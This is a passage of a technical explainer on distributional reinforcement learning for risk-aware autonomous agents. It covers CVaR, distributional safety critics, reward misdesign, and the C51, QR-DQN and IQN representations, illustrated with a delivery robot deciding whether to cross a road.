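# Learned return distributions for cautious decisions by autonomous agents: how to learn, check, read and use them

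## What a return distribution is and when it changes a decision

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Most of its methods predict the average total reward that will follow each available action. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts a probability distribution over all the possible totals, so a rare disaster shows up as a separate possibility instead of being hidden in an average. This matters most for machines that must act cautiously, such as vehicles and robots. The mathematics goes back to the 1970s, while the deep-learning methods now in use date from 2017.

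### Agents, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard basic vocabulary. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent observes a state, which describes the present situation, and picks an action. The environment then produces a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode runs from a starting state to a terminal one, such as an arrival or a crash.

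The return is the total reward from the present step until the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps it is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The discount also sets how far ahead the agent looks. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds, which would be too short for driving on most roads.

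The same action in the same state can lead to different returns, because the environment is random and the policy may be too. The usual approach averages these returns. The average return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy is the action's value, Q(s,a), and a mean-greedy agent takes the action with the highest value. Richard Bellman, who developed the mathematics of such step-by-step decisions, wrote in 1957 that almost everyone agreed on using "some average of the possible outcomes" to measure a policy. In his MIT lecture *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare starts from that remark and argues that expected values describe random systems poorly.

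### The return distribution, its quantiles and its tail

Let Z(s,a) be the random return before any averaging. The return distribution gives the probabilities of all the values Z(s,a) can take, and Q(s,a) is its mean. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) uses the term "value distribution". *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland and colleagues, 2018) instead uses "return distribution function", as the more exact term for a map from states and actions to distributions over returns.

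The cumulative distribution function F(z) is the probability that the return is z or less. The quantile function q(τ) inverts this, giving the smallest return z for which F(z) is at least τ. The 0.5-quantile is thus the median, and the worst 5% of outcomes fall at or below the 0.05-quantile.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compute it by averaging quantiles:

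CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to α.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible return. Poupart (2025), in *Lecture 9*, averages the upper tail instead, which suits quantities such as losses, where high values are bad. Here the lower tail is the relevant one because higher returns are better.

### A robot at the kerb

A delivery robot stands beside a busy road and can CROSS now or WAIT. CROSS returns +10 with probability 0.95 and −50 with probability 0.05, when there is a collision. WAIT returns +8 or +4 with equal probability, depending on how soon the traffic clears. The mean return of CROSS is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, and the mean return of WAIT is 6. A robot that picks the action with the higher mean return therefore crosses, and on average one crossing in 20 ends in a collision.

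For CROSS, the worst tenth of outcomes includes all the collisions, which have probability 0.05, and an equal probability of safe crossings, so CVaR(0.1) = (0.05 × −50 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −20. For WAIT, every outcome in the worst tenth has a return of +4, so CVaR(0.1) is +4 and a robot that maximises CVaR at this level waits.

| α | CVaR of CROSS | CVaR of WAIT | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
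| 0.05 | −50 | +4 | WAIT |
| 0.1 | −20 | +4 | WAIT |
| 0.25 | −2 | +4 | WAIT |
| 0.5 | +4 | +4 | tie |
| 0.75 | +6 | +5.3 | CROSS |
| 1 (the mean) | +7 | +6 | CROSS |

Many papers, including *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026), write CVaR as the expected return given that the return is at or below the α-quantile. For smooth distributions, this equals the average of the quantiles up to α, but it fails for CROSS. The 0.1-quantile of CROSS is +10 and every possible return is +10 or less, so the formula gives 7, the plain mean, which hides the risk of a collision. Agents that represent a distribution by a finite set of points routinely concentrate probability on single values like this, so averaging the quantiles is safer.

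The two distributions don't determine which α is right. Bellemare's lecture cites a 1980 experiment by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam in which foraging birds facing the same odds chose differently depending on their needs. Well-fed birds preferred a guaranteed amount of food to a 50–50 gamble, and hungry birds preferred the gamble.

When the designer can say how bad a collision is compared with a delay, a better reward can make the robot wait without a return distribution. Murphy points out that maximising the expected sum of rewards is an instance of maximising expected utility. On that view, a designer who wants the robot to wait has set the collision penalty too low, and raising it above 70 brings the mean of CROSS below 6. This approach is harder to apply when the goal concerns the odds, such as "keep the worst tenth of trips above zero", because the penalty needed depends on a collision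 probability that the designer may not know in advance.

### When the shape can matter

Caution does not change every choice. One action first-order stochastically dominates another when its quantile is at least as high at every τ and higher at some. A criterion is monotone if improving some of the returns never lowers the score. The mean, every quantile, and CVaR at every level are monotone. No monotone criterion ranks a dominant action below the one it dominates, though some may score the two as equal. A cautious agent that uses a monotone criterion therefore has no reason to choose differently from an agent that maximizes the mean.

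An action can dominate another and still have a wider spread of returns. Suppose the robot could also take a DETOUR that returned +4 or +20 with equal probability. DETOUR dominates WAIT, since it matches WAIT in the lower half of outcomes and beats it by 12 in the upper half, yet its variance is 64 against 4. A designer who scored actions by the mean minus a multiple of the variance, one of the risk-sensitive objectives that Poupart lists, would choose WAIT whenever the multiple exceeded 0.1. This criterion is not monotone, meaning that it can prefer a dominated action, because it penalises unusually high returns as well as low ones.

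Neither CROSS nor WAIT dominates the other. WAIT is better by 54 in the lowest 5% of quantiles, while CROSS is better by 6 from there to the median and by 2 above it. Prasad measures this kind of conflict with the excess Wasserstein gap, which is the 1-Wasserstein distance between two return distributions minus the absolute difference of their means. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average absolute difference between the distributions' quantiles. Here the distance is 0.05 × 54 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.4 and the means differ by 1, so the gap is 5.4.

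Prasad proves that the gap is zero exactly when one action dominates the other or the two distributions coincide. Otherwise, the gap is twice the smaller of the two areas of advantage. Here the smaller area is WAIT's 2.7 advantage in the tail, so the gap is 5.4. Under a monotone criterion, the shape of a return distribution can therefore change a decision only where the gap is positive.

It does not always do so even there. If the collision probability rose from 0.05 to 0.1, the mean of CROSS would fall to 4, and WAIT would have the higher mean and the higher CVaR at every level. The gap would still grow to 6.8, because CROSS would still have higher upper quantiles. WAIT would then dominate CROSS in the weaker, second-order sense, which Martin and colleagues describe as a comparison of CVaR at all levels at once, and no risk-averse robot would cross. A positive gap shows that some monotone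 criterion ranks the actions differently from the mean, but it takes a separate calculation to find out whether the criterion in use does.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Few agents can afford to run every action to the end of the episode thousands of times. The standard way round this is a recursion. For averages, Bellman's equation states that the value of an action equals the expected reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state and action. The distributional version removes the averaging:

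Z(s,a) =ᴰ R(s,a) + γZ(S′,A′)

In words, the return from the current state and action has the same distribution as the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state and action. The letter D means that the two sides are equal in distribution, so they have the same probabilities, though a draw from one need not match a draw from the other. Bellemare and colleagues identify three sources of randomness on the right-hand side: the reward, the move to the next state and action, and the return from there.

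Bellemare's lecture breaks the calculation into four operations, which WAIT can illustrate. Suppose that γ is 0.8 and that waiting one step earns nothing. The robot then finds, with equal probability, a clear road that will earn it +10 or a blocked one that will earn it +5. The first operation looks up the return distribution of each possible next state, here the single values +10 and +5. The second multiplies them by the discount, giving +8 and +4. The third adds the reward for waiting, which is zero here; if it were −1, the values would become +7 and +3. The fourth mixes the distributions in proportion to the probabilities of the next states, here half and half. Mixing keeps +8 and +4 as separate possible returns, whereas averaging them would give +6, a return the robot never receives.

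The equation needs an independence assumption. Bellemare and colleagues assume that the three sources of randomness are independent, but a collision violates this because it changes the reward and the next state together. *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012) uses a weaker assumption that is sufficient, which is that once the next state is known, the reward just received gives no further information about the future return.

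### Chance, ignorance and peaks

Two kinds of uncertainty can widen a predicted distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, so more data would not remove it. A robot with perfect traffic statistics would still face a one-in-20 risk at this kerb.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A robot that has crossed ten times without harm cannot tell a collision rate of one in 20 from one in 1,000, because even at the higher rate ten safe crossings in a row are more likely than not.

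The return distribution as defined above contains only the first kind. Bellemare and colleagues stress that Z describes the randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about that environment. But Prasad notes that the spread of a trained network's output mixes the two, so a wide prediction for CROSS might mean that the traffic is dangerous or that the robot has seldom crossed.

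A return peak is a separate cluster of probability in the return distribution, such as the two at −50 and +10 for CROSS. An outcome mode is a distinct kind of future, such as arriving, colliding or getting stuck. The peaks and modes match for CROSS, but they don't always. If WAIT sometimes ended in a late arrival and sometimes in a breakdown, and both had a return of +4, the two outcomes would share one peak.

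A single event can also produce a prediction with two peaks. Bellemare and colleagues found this in the video game Pong, around the scoring of a point. The exact moment of the reward depended on internal registers of the game that the agent could not observe, and the agent's state did not record rewards already received, so the prediction still gave some probability to that reward still being to come.

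### From variance to the whole distribution

Bellemare and colleagues trace the distributional view to work by Jaquette in 1973, Sobel in 1982 and White in 1988. Sobel derived a formula for the variance of the discounted return. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates this formula and uses it to approximate the return distribution from its mean and variance alone. Morimura and colleagues review the first steps within reinforcement learning, including a 1998 recursion by Dearden and colleagues for the second moment, the average of the squared return. The recursion follows from squaring "reward plus discounted future return", and subtracting the squared mean from the second moment gives the variance. Later algorithms by Sato and colleagues in 2001 and Engel and colleagues in 2005 learned the mean and variance from experience, assuming that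 returns follow a bell curve.

That assumption would give the robot badly wrong probabilities. A bell curve with the mean and variance of CROSS (7 and 171) puts about two-fifths of its probability above +10, though no return is ever that high. It also gives a return of −50 or below a probability of less than 1 in 100,000, when the true probability is 1 in 20.

To lift the restriction, Morimura and colleagues derived a recursion for the full probability density of the return, which they first presented in 2010 and named the distributional Bellman equation. Their practical algorithms still fitted a chosen family of curves, but the choice now included heavy-tailed and skewed ones, and the user could read a quantile of the return directly from the fitted curve. They wanted agents to account for risk, because an agent that keeps only the expected return lacks the information it needs to avoid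 a rare large loss.

Bellemare and colleagues made a broader claim in 2017, that the distribution matters even to an agent with no interest in risk. They trained an agent on 57 Atari games to predict return distributions over 51 fixed values, but had it choose actions by the mean alone. Its mean score across the games was 701% of a human baseline and its median was 178%, against 228% and 79% for DQN, the comparable agent that predicted only averages. If the agents could calculate returns exactly, they should perform the same, because the distributional equation implies the ordinary one for the means. Bellemare and colleagues think distributions help when the agent has to approximate. In Space Invaders, the predictions represented losing and survival as separate outcomes, where a single average would have described neither. They also suggest that predicting many probabilities at once gives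 the network more to learn from, and that the training loss is easier to minimise. Poupart adds that errors in the separate probabilities may cancel when the agent takes the mean.

These are still only candidate explanations, as the authors say. The result did establish distributional methods as a field, which now has a textbook, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023). But high game scores are weak evidence that a robot can safely act on the tail of its predictions. Prasad cites later studies in which distributional training improved performance even though the learned distributions were inaccurate, so an agent can play very well while its estimate of a one-in-20 disaster is wrong.

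## Deciding what the distribution should measure

A return distribution covers only what its designer chose to measure, so a robot could predict its returns perfectly and still miss a disaster. Before training, the designer decides which events earn a reward or penalty, whether to total safety separately, how much weight to give the distant future, and what later behaviour to assume when predicting returns.

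### Harms that the reward leaves out

Suppose that in 3 of every 100 crossings the robot arrives safely, but a cyclist swerves to avoid it and falls. The reward covers only arrivals, delays and collisions with the robot, so these crossings return +10 like any other success, and the return distribution of CROSS does not change. More data would not reveal the falls. A more cautious rule would not help either, because CVaR at every level is still computed from the same two returns.

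In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them in detail. They warn that leaving something out of the reward amounts to being indifferent to it. For instance, if the reward counts progress but not the passenger's experience, the car may learn to accelerate harshly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that what the reward should contain also varies with the region, the weather and the type of road.

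Including a harm is not enough if its penalty is too small. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return. Using CVaR would not correct this, because the CVaR of a certain outcome equals its return at every level, so the certain crash would still rank above staying parked.

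They then worked out, for each reward, the collision rate at which driving is as good as staying parked. The same check works for the robot. If staying in the depot returns 0, a crossing with collision probability p has a mean return of 10(1 − p) − 50p, which is zero at p = 1/6. A robot that maximises mean return would therefore leave the depot even if almost one crossing in six ended in a collision. Lowering the break-even probability to one in 10,000 would require a collision penalty of about 100,000.

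Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how safely drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 drive, and none of the nine driving rewards required safer driving than that, although one of the nine came from a racing game. If the penalty is very large, however, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy or raising the penalty gradually during training. Raising the penalty changes the return distribution, so a critic (the part of the agent that makes the predictions) has to keep relearning it.

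Of the 19 papers, 13 also rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. These extra rewards become part of the return. If the reward penalises lane changes, for example, moving over to give a pedestrian more room lowers the return, so careful driving can make up much of the lower tail.

### A separate distribution for safety

A designer can combine performance and safety in one number. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a power grid by subtracting λ times the safety violations from the reward, and the critic learns the distribution of the result. A slow, safe trip and a fast, dangerous one can then have the same return. If λ is 1, a slow trip with a reward of 4 and no violations returns 4, as does a fast trip with a reward of 10 and violations of 6.

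A distributional safety critic instead learns the distribution of the accumulated safety cost alone. (Learning a joint distribution over several reward components is a further option.) Each unsafe step adds to the cost, and C is the total. High costs are bad, so CVaR here averages the largest fraction α of them. The objective in Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, is to

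maximise E[return] subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ d,

where d is the limit the designer sets. Their full version also requires the policy to keep some randomness, so that the agent goes on exploring. The usual way to train under such a limit, which goes back at least to *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), is to turn it into a price λ on risk, called a Lagrange multiplier:

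maximise E[return] − λ(CVaR_α(C) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. A reward critic learns the average return of each action, and a safety critic learns the quantiles of its cost.
2. The agent averages the highest quantiles to estimate each action's tail cost.
3. The policy shifts towards actions with a high average return minus λ times the tail cost.
4. The price rises if the tail cost is over the limit and falls if it is under. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, write this as λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR_α(C) − d)), where η sets the size of the adjustment.

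Suppose the limit is 25, the tail cost is 45, η is 0.01 and λ is 0.5. The update raises λ to 0.7. If an action brings 3 more reward than its alternative but also 5 more tail cost, it scores 0.5 higher than the alternative before the update and 0.5 lower after it.

The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, because training searches for it. If C is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, CVaR_α(C) equals the collision probability divided by α, as long as that probability is no larger than α. For CROSS at α = 0.1, the CVaR is 0.5. Limiting it to 0.1 would allow a collision probability of at most 0.01, which is the same as limiting the mean cost to 0.01. A tail constraint adds something to a mean constraint only when nonzero costs vary in size, as when C counts the steps spent in a danger zone.

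Yang and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that navigate among hazards. Each unsafe interaction added 1 to the cost, episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 25 in the two harder tasks, PointGoal and CarButton. They trained each method with ten random seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes. They defined the tail as the worst half of episodes (α = 0.5). One version of the safety critic learned quantiles, and another assumed costs follow a bell curve.

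| Task | Method | Mean return | Mean cost | Mean cost, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | No constraint | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 |
| PointGoal | Quantiles, limit on mean | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 |
| PointGoal | Bell curve, limit on tail | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| PointGoal | Quantiles, limit on tail | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| CarButton | No constraint | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| CarButton | Quantiles, limit on mean | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
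| CarButton | Bell curve, limit on tail | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| CarButton | Quantiles, limit on tail | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Only the quantile critic with a tail limit kept the worst half under 25, and it lost most of the return as a result. In CarButton, the robot became safe largely by doing very little of its task.

The bell-curve version failed. Its multiplier soon settled at a small value, apparently because the critic's estimates were under the limit while the real costs were not. Keswani and colleagues avoid this by updating the multiplier from the costs of recent episodes instead of the critic's estimates. But in their driving simulation, where each collision or departure from the road cost 1, no method brought the average cost down to the limit of 0.1 per episode, which they attribute to the randomness of the traffic.

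*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) applied a stricter test, requiring an average cost of no more than 25 over the worst tenth of episodes. Its agent, which also used a quantile safety critic, passed on every seed in three of four simulated walking and running tasks. The agent failed all four navigation tasks, with worst-tenth costs between 204 and 468. The two standard methods tested for comparison also failed those four tasks.

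This does not contradict the earlier result, since Yang and colleagues looked at the worst half and trained for 4.5 million steps instead of one million. But it does weaken the case for crediting the distributional critic. A version that penalised only the mean cost was just as safe in the two running tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. They found that agents controlled the tail only in tasks where a policy could reliably be safe and earn a high return in the same episode, and such episodes were rare in the navigation tasks.

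### Discount and horizon

Discounting can make a late disaster count for very little. With γ at 0.99, an event 300 steps ahead has a weight of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so a penalty of −50 counts as about −2.5. Suppose that crossing earned +10 at once but committed the robot to a route where the 5% risk of a collision came at a junction 300 steps later. The possible returns of CROSS would be +10 and about +7.5. CROSS would then dominate WAIT, which returns +8 or +4, so no monotone criterion, however cautious, could favour waiting.

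The effect depends on the length of a step. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 300 steps in 30 seconds. If it decided once a second, it would reach the same junction in 30 steps, and the penalty would count as −37. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed fully stated the reward, the discount, the time step and the conditions that end an episode, so readers of the other nine could not make this calculation.

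Discounting also shrinks later safety costs, which complicates any limit on an episode's total cost. Yang and colleagues convert such a limit to a discounted one by assuming that costs fall evenly over the episode, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) makes the same assumption. At a discount of 0.99, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes a discounted limit of 2.5. But 25 unsafe steps in a row have a discounted cost of 22 if they come at the start and only 1.1 if they begin 300 steps later. Yang and colleagues accept that real costs are uneven, but reply that a late cluster still counts once the robot gets close, because their agent applies the limit from every state in its stored experience. However, by the time the robot is that close, it may be too late to avoid the cluster.

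With a fixed horizon and no discounting, the −50 would count in full up to the last step and not at all after it. The critic would also need the remaining time as an input, since a robot with 10 steps left has a different future from one with 500.

Limits on undiscounted cost are easier to interpret. If the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode is at most 0.01, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind that is exact at a discount factor of 1. Below 1, the true probability can exceed the target by a margin that grows with the horizon and the strength of the discounting. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adds an undiscounted running total of the cost to the state, so the limit applies to the cost the agent has actually accumulated.

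But training without a discount is harder. *SaFormer* (2023) reports experiments in which two established methods became extremely unstable and broke their constraints when the cost discount factor was 1. A common compromise is to train with discounted costs and test undiscounted totals over whole episodes, as Tetteh and Fleming do. The test can expose a danger late in an episode, but the critic still gives that danger little weight when the agent chooses an action.

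### The behaviour that the prediction assumes

The return after CROSS depends on what the robot does once it is in the road. The 5% collision risk might hold only if the robot stops halfway when a car appears. If it never stopped and the risk were 20%, the mean return of CROSS would be −2 instead of 7. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines a separate return distribution for each policy. In that paper, a policy may also react to the rewards collected so far, in which case the same action in the same place can have different distributions.

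Data from an older policy is still usable if the critic learns by bootstrapping, which means training each prediction towards the observed reward or cost plus the critic's own prediction for the next state. Yang and colleagues' critic draws the next action from the current policy, so it predicts the results of current behaviour even when the recorded step is old. A critic trained on the totals of complete recorded episodes instead describes the policy that produced them. Older policies still influence a bootstrapped critic, because they determined which situations are in the data.

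Exploration creates a similar mismatch. While collecting data, Tetteh and Fleming's agent adjusts its actions to try promising but uncertain ones. The policy it trains does not include this adjustment, and the final tests also remove the policy's remaining randomness. A prediction that is accurate for one of these behaviours can be too pessimistic or too optimistic for another.

Human supervision can make a dangerous action appear safe. Knox and colleagues note that safety drivers often prevent collisions by taking over. If a supervisor prevented nine in ten of the robot's collisions, the recorded collision rate would be 0.5% instead of 5%. A critic trained on those records would estimate the CVaR(0.1) of CROSS as +7, but its value without the supervisor is −20. Since WAIT scores +4, even a cautious robot would start crossing once the supervisor had gone.

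Some safety critics are designed to estimate costs for better behaviour than the agent's own. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024), for example, sets the training target using the lowest predicted cost among all possible next actions. Such a critic estimates whether the agent could still avoid harm, which is useful for planning an escape. But it can give a low cost to stepping into the road because the robot could step back, even if the robot's policy is to keep going.

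Changing the decision rule also changes the agent's later behaviour. If a designer trains a critic for a robot that picks the action with the highest mean return, then has the robot choose by CVaR instead, the robot's choices further along the route will differ from those on which the critic's estimates are based.

### Questions for a reviewer

- Which injuries or losses would leave the return unchanged? Work through an accident that harms someone other than the robot and its passengers.
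- At what collision rate does operating score the same as staying parked?
- Does the critic predict safety cost separately, and do real episode costs or the critic's own estimates set the multiplier?
- How long is one step, and how much does the worst penalty count at the latest point where this action could cause it?
- Did the developers test undiscounted costs over whole episodes, and for what fraction of the worst ones?
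- Whose later actions does the prediction assume: the deployed policy's, an older or exploring policy's, a supervised robot's, or the safest possible ones?

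## Learning the distribution with bins or quantiles

An agent cannot apply the distributional Bellman equation exactly, because the number of possible returns grows too fast. If each of the next 20 steps can go two ways, there may be more than a million possible returns. The standard algorithms instead represent every distribution with a fixed number of atoms, which are return values, each with a probability. C51, the algorithm behind the 2017 Atari results of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes the atoms' values and learns their probabilities. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which gives every atom the same probability and learns its value.

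C51 and QR-DQN both modify DQN, whose neural network takes in a state and outputs one average return for each action. DQN trains on stored transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An older copy of the network predicts returns for the next state, so the training targets do not shift at every update. Both algorithms keep this arrangement but give each action a set of outputs that describe a distribution of returns.

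### C51: fixed values, learned probabilities

The name comes from the 51 atoms that Bellemare and colleagues used. They spaced them evenly from −10 to +10, so neighbouring atoms were 0.4 apart. The network outputs 51 scores for each action, and a softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. One update on a transition with reward r then runs as follows:

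1. Compute the mean return of each action in the next state and pick the action with the highest.
2. Move each of that action's atoms from z to r + γz. If the episode has ended, use r alone.
3. Move any atom that has left the range back to the nearest end.
4. Split the probability of each moved atom between the two fixed atoms on either side of it, with more going to the nearer one. This step is the projection.
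5. Adjust the network to reduce the cross-entropy −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ, where mᵢ is the target probability of atom i and pᵢ is the predicted one.

Suppose the atoms are at the integers, the reward is 1 and the discount is 0.9. An atom at 2 moves to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. This is 80% of the way from 2 to 3, so 20% of its probability goes to 2 and 80% to 3. An atom at 5 moves to 5.5, so its probability is split equally between 5 and 6. If the next state had probability 0.7 at 2 and 0.3 at 5, the target would have probability 0.14 at 2, 0.56 at 3, and 0.15 each at 5 and 6. The gradient for each atom's score is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so if the network gave the atom at 3 a probability of only 0.3, gradient descent would raise that atom's score.

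The projection preserves the mean, since 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8, but it adds spread. Here, a certain value gains a variance of 0.16. The added variance accumulates as predictions pass back from state to state. With atoms 0.4 apart and a discount of 0.99, the predicted standard deviation of a certain return can reach 1.4. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that many of their learned distributions looked like bell curves, even though the Atari games are deterministic, and they suspected that this kind of added spread was the cause.

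Cross-entropy does not depend on the distance between atoms, so probability on the wrong atom adds the same loss whether that atom is next to the right one or at the other end of the range. The 1-Wasserstein distance does depend on it, but minimising it on single transitions gives the wrong answer. Suppose the robot predicts a collision with probability μ and then observes one crossing. The distance between the prediction and the outcome is proportional to 1 − μ after a collision and to μ after a safe crossing. If the true collision rate is 0.05, the average distance is proportional to 0.05(1 − μ) + 0.95μ, which is lowest at μ = 0, so the robot would learn that collisions never happen. The average cross-entropy, −0.05 log μ − 0.95 log(1 − μ), is lowest at the true rate, μ = 0.05.

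### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities, learned values

QR-DQN uses N atoms with probability 1/N each. Atom i estimates the quantile at the midpoint of the i-th slice of probability:

τᵢ = (2i − 1) / 2N

Five equally weighted atoms estimate the quantiles at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Dabney and colleagues show that no other placement of N equally weighted atoms comes closer to the true distribution in 1-Wasserstein distance.

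To learn a quantile from samples, the agent needs a loss that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. If u is the target minus the estimate, the quantile loss is τu when u is positive and (1 − τ)|u| when it is negative. At τ = 0.1, an overestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the average loss is lowest when a tenth of the targets fall below the estimate. The 2017 paper gives the correct formula but swaps the two weights in its prose; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them correctly. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this loss gives unbiased gradients from single samples.

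In its simplest form, with a table of estimates instead of a network, the method is called quantile temporal-difference learning. If η is the learning rate, each update is:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η(τᵢ − the fraction of targets below θᵢ)

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the next state's five estimates are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10. The targets are then 1, 2.8, 4.6, 6.4 and 10. If the current estimate at τ = 0.1 is 3, two of the five targets are below it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate changes by 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.15, to 2.85. If the estimate at τ = 0.9 is 5, three targets are below it, and it changes by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15, to 5.15.

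Each update depends only on how many targets fall below the estimate. If the lowest target were −1,000 instead of 1, neither update would change. Large errors therefore cannot distort the estimates, but a single catastrophic outcome also moves them no further than a mildly bad one.

QR-DQN applies the same loss to every pair of a predicted atom and a target atom, then trains the network by gradient descent. It needs no projection or preset range, because the atoms can move anywhere. Dabney and colleagues used 200 atoms for Atari. They tested the table version in a small grid world with random movement, where they could estimate the true distribution from 1,000 rollouts. With 32 quantiles and a fixed policy, the learned distribution came close to that estimate.

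### IQN: any quantile on request

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) removed the fixed list of quantile levels in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Their network, IQN, takes a level τ as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level. It turns τ into 64 cosine values, passes them through a small layer, and multiplies its state features by the result.

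For each training transition, the agent draws two independent sets of random levels between 0 and 1. It estimates return quantiles for the current state and action at the first set of levels, and for the next state and its best action at the second. It then applies the quantile loss to every pair of estimates, one from each set. To choose an action, it draws 32 levels, averages the resulting quantiles for each action and takes the action with the highest average. Drawing more levels from the lower tail would make the agent cautious, as the later section on risk rules explains.

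The accuracy of an IQN depends on the size of the network and the amount of training, not on a preset number of atoms. But randomly sampled levels can miss a rare event. The probability that 32 levels all fall above 0.05 is 0.95³², or 19%, so in about one decision in five, a robot with a perfectly trained IQN would average the returns of CROSS without including a collision. The true quantile function of CROSS also jumps from −50 to +10 at τ = 0.05. A network whose output changes smoothly with τ must approximate that jump with a slope, so it predicts intermediate returns that never occur.

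Recent papers still use these designs. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) uses separate implicit quantile critics to predict reward and safety cost for policies that transfer from simulation to the real world. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) follows QR-DQN instead.

### What each representation does to CROSS

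The table shows how well different sets of atoms can represent CROSS, assuming training works perfectly and the agent observes the final returns directly.

| Representation | Probability of disaster | Mean | CVaR(0.1) | CVaR(0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5% at −50 | 7 | −20 | −2 |
| 51 bins, −10 to 10 | 5% at −10 | 9 | 0 | +6 |
| 51 bins, −60 to 20 | 5% near −50 | 7 | −20.6 | −3.0 |
| 5 quantiles | none | 10 | +10 | +10 |
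| 51 quantiles | 5.9% at −50 | 6.5 | −25.3 | −4.1 |
| 200 quantiles | 5% at −50 | 7 | −20 | −2 |

With C51's Atari range, the learned probability of a collision is right, but its return becomes −10 instead of −50. WAIT is unaffected because its returns, +4 and +8, are both atoms. A robot that maximises CVaR(0.1) still waits, because the CVaR is 0 for CROSS and +4 for WAIT. At α = 0.25, however, it crosses, although the true CVaR of CROSS at that level is −2. Bellemare and colleagues chose the range from preliminary experiments on five games, and they describe it as treating all extreme returns as equivalent. That may be harmless in a game, but it can give a robot the same return for a scrape as for a fatal crash.

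A wider range also causes errors, because it spreads the same number of atoms further apart. If 51 atoms had to cover a range from −100,000 to +20, to include the collision penalty of 100,000 from the previous section, they would be 2,000 apart. The projection would represent WAIT's ordinary returns of +4 and +8 as mixtures of +20 and −1,980, with a probability of about 0.7% on the lower atom. The mean would still be 6, but the CVaR(0.1) of waiting safely would appear to be −120.

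Five quantiles miss the collision because the lowest midpoint, 0.1, is above the collision's 5% probability. If the lowest estimate starts at −20, only 5% of returns are below it, so its average update is positive and it rises until it reaches +10. The 51-atom critic gives each atom a probability of 1/51. Its three lowest midpoints (about 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05) fall within the worst 5% of returns, so it assigns the collision a probability of 3/51. In general, N quantiles can miss any event with a probability below 1/(2N), which is one in 400 for 200 atoms.

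With ten quantiles, the lowest midpoint is exactly 0.05, and every value between −50 and +10 has 5% of returns below it. The quantile loss is therefore equally low at all of these values, so the data does not determine where the lowest atom ends up. The estimated CVaR(0.1) equals that atom here, so it could be anything from −50 to +10.

### Contraction and instability

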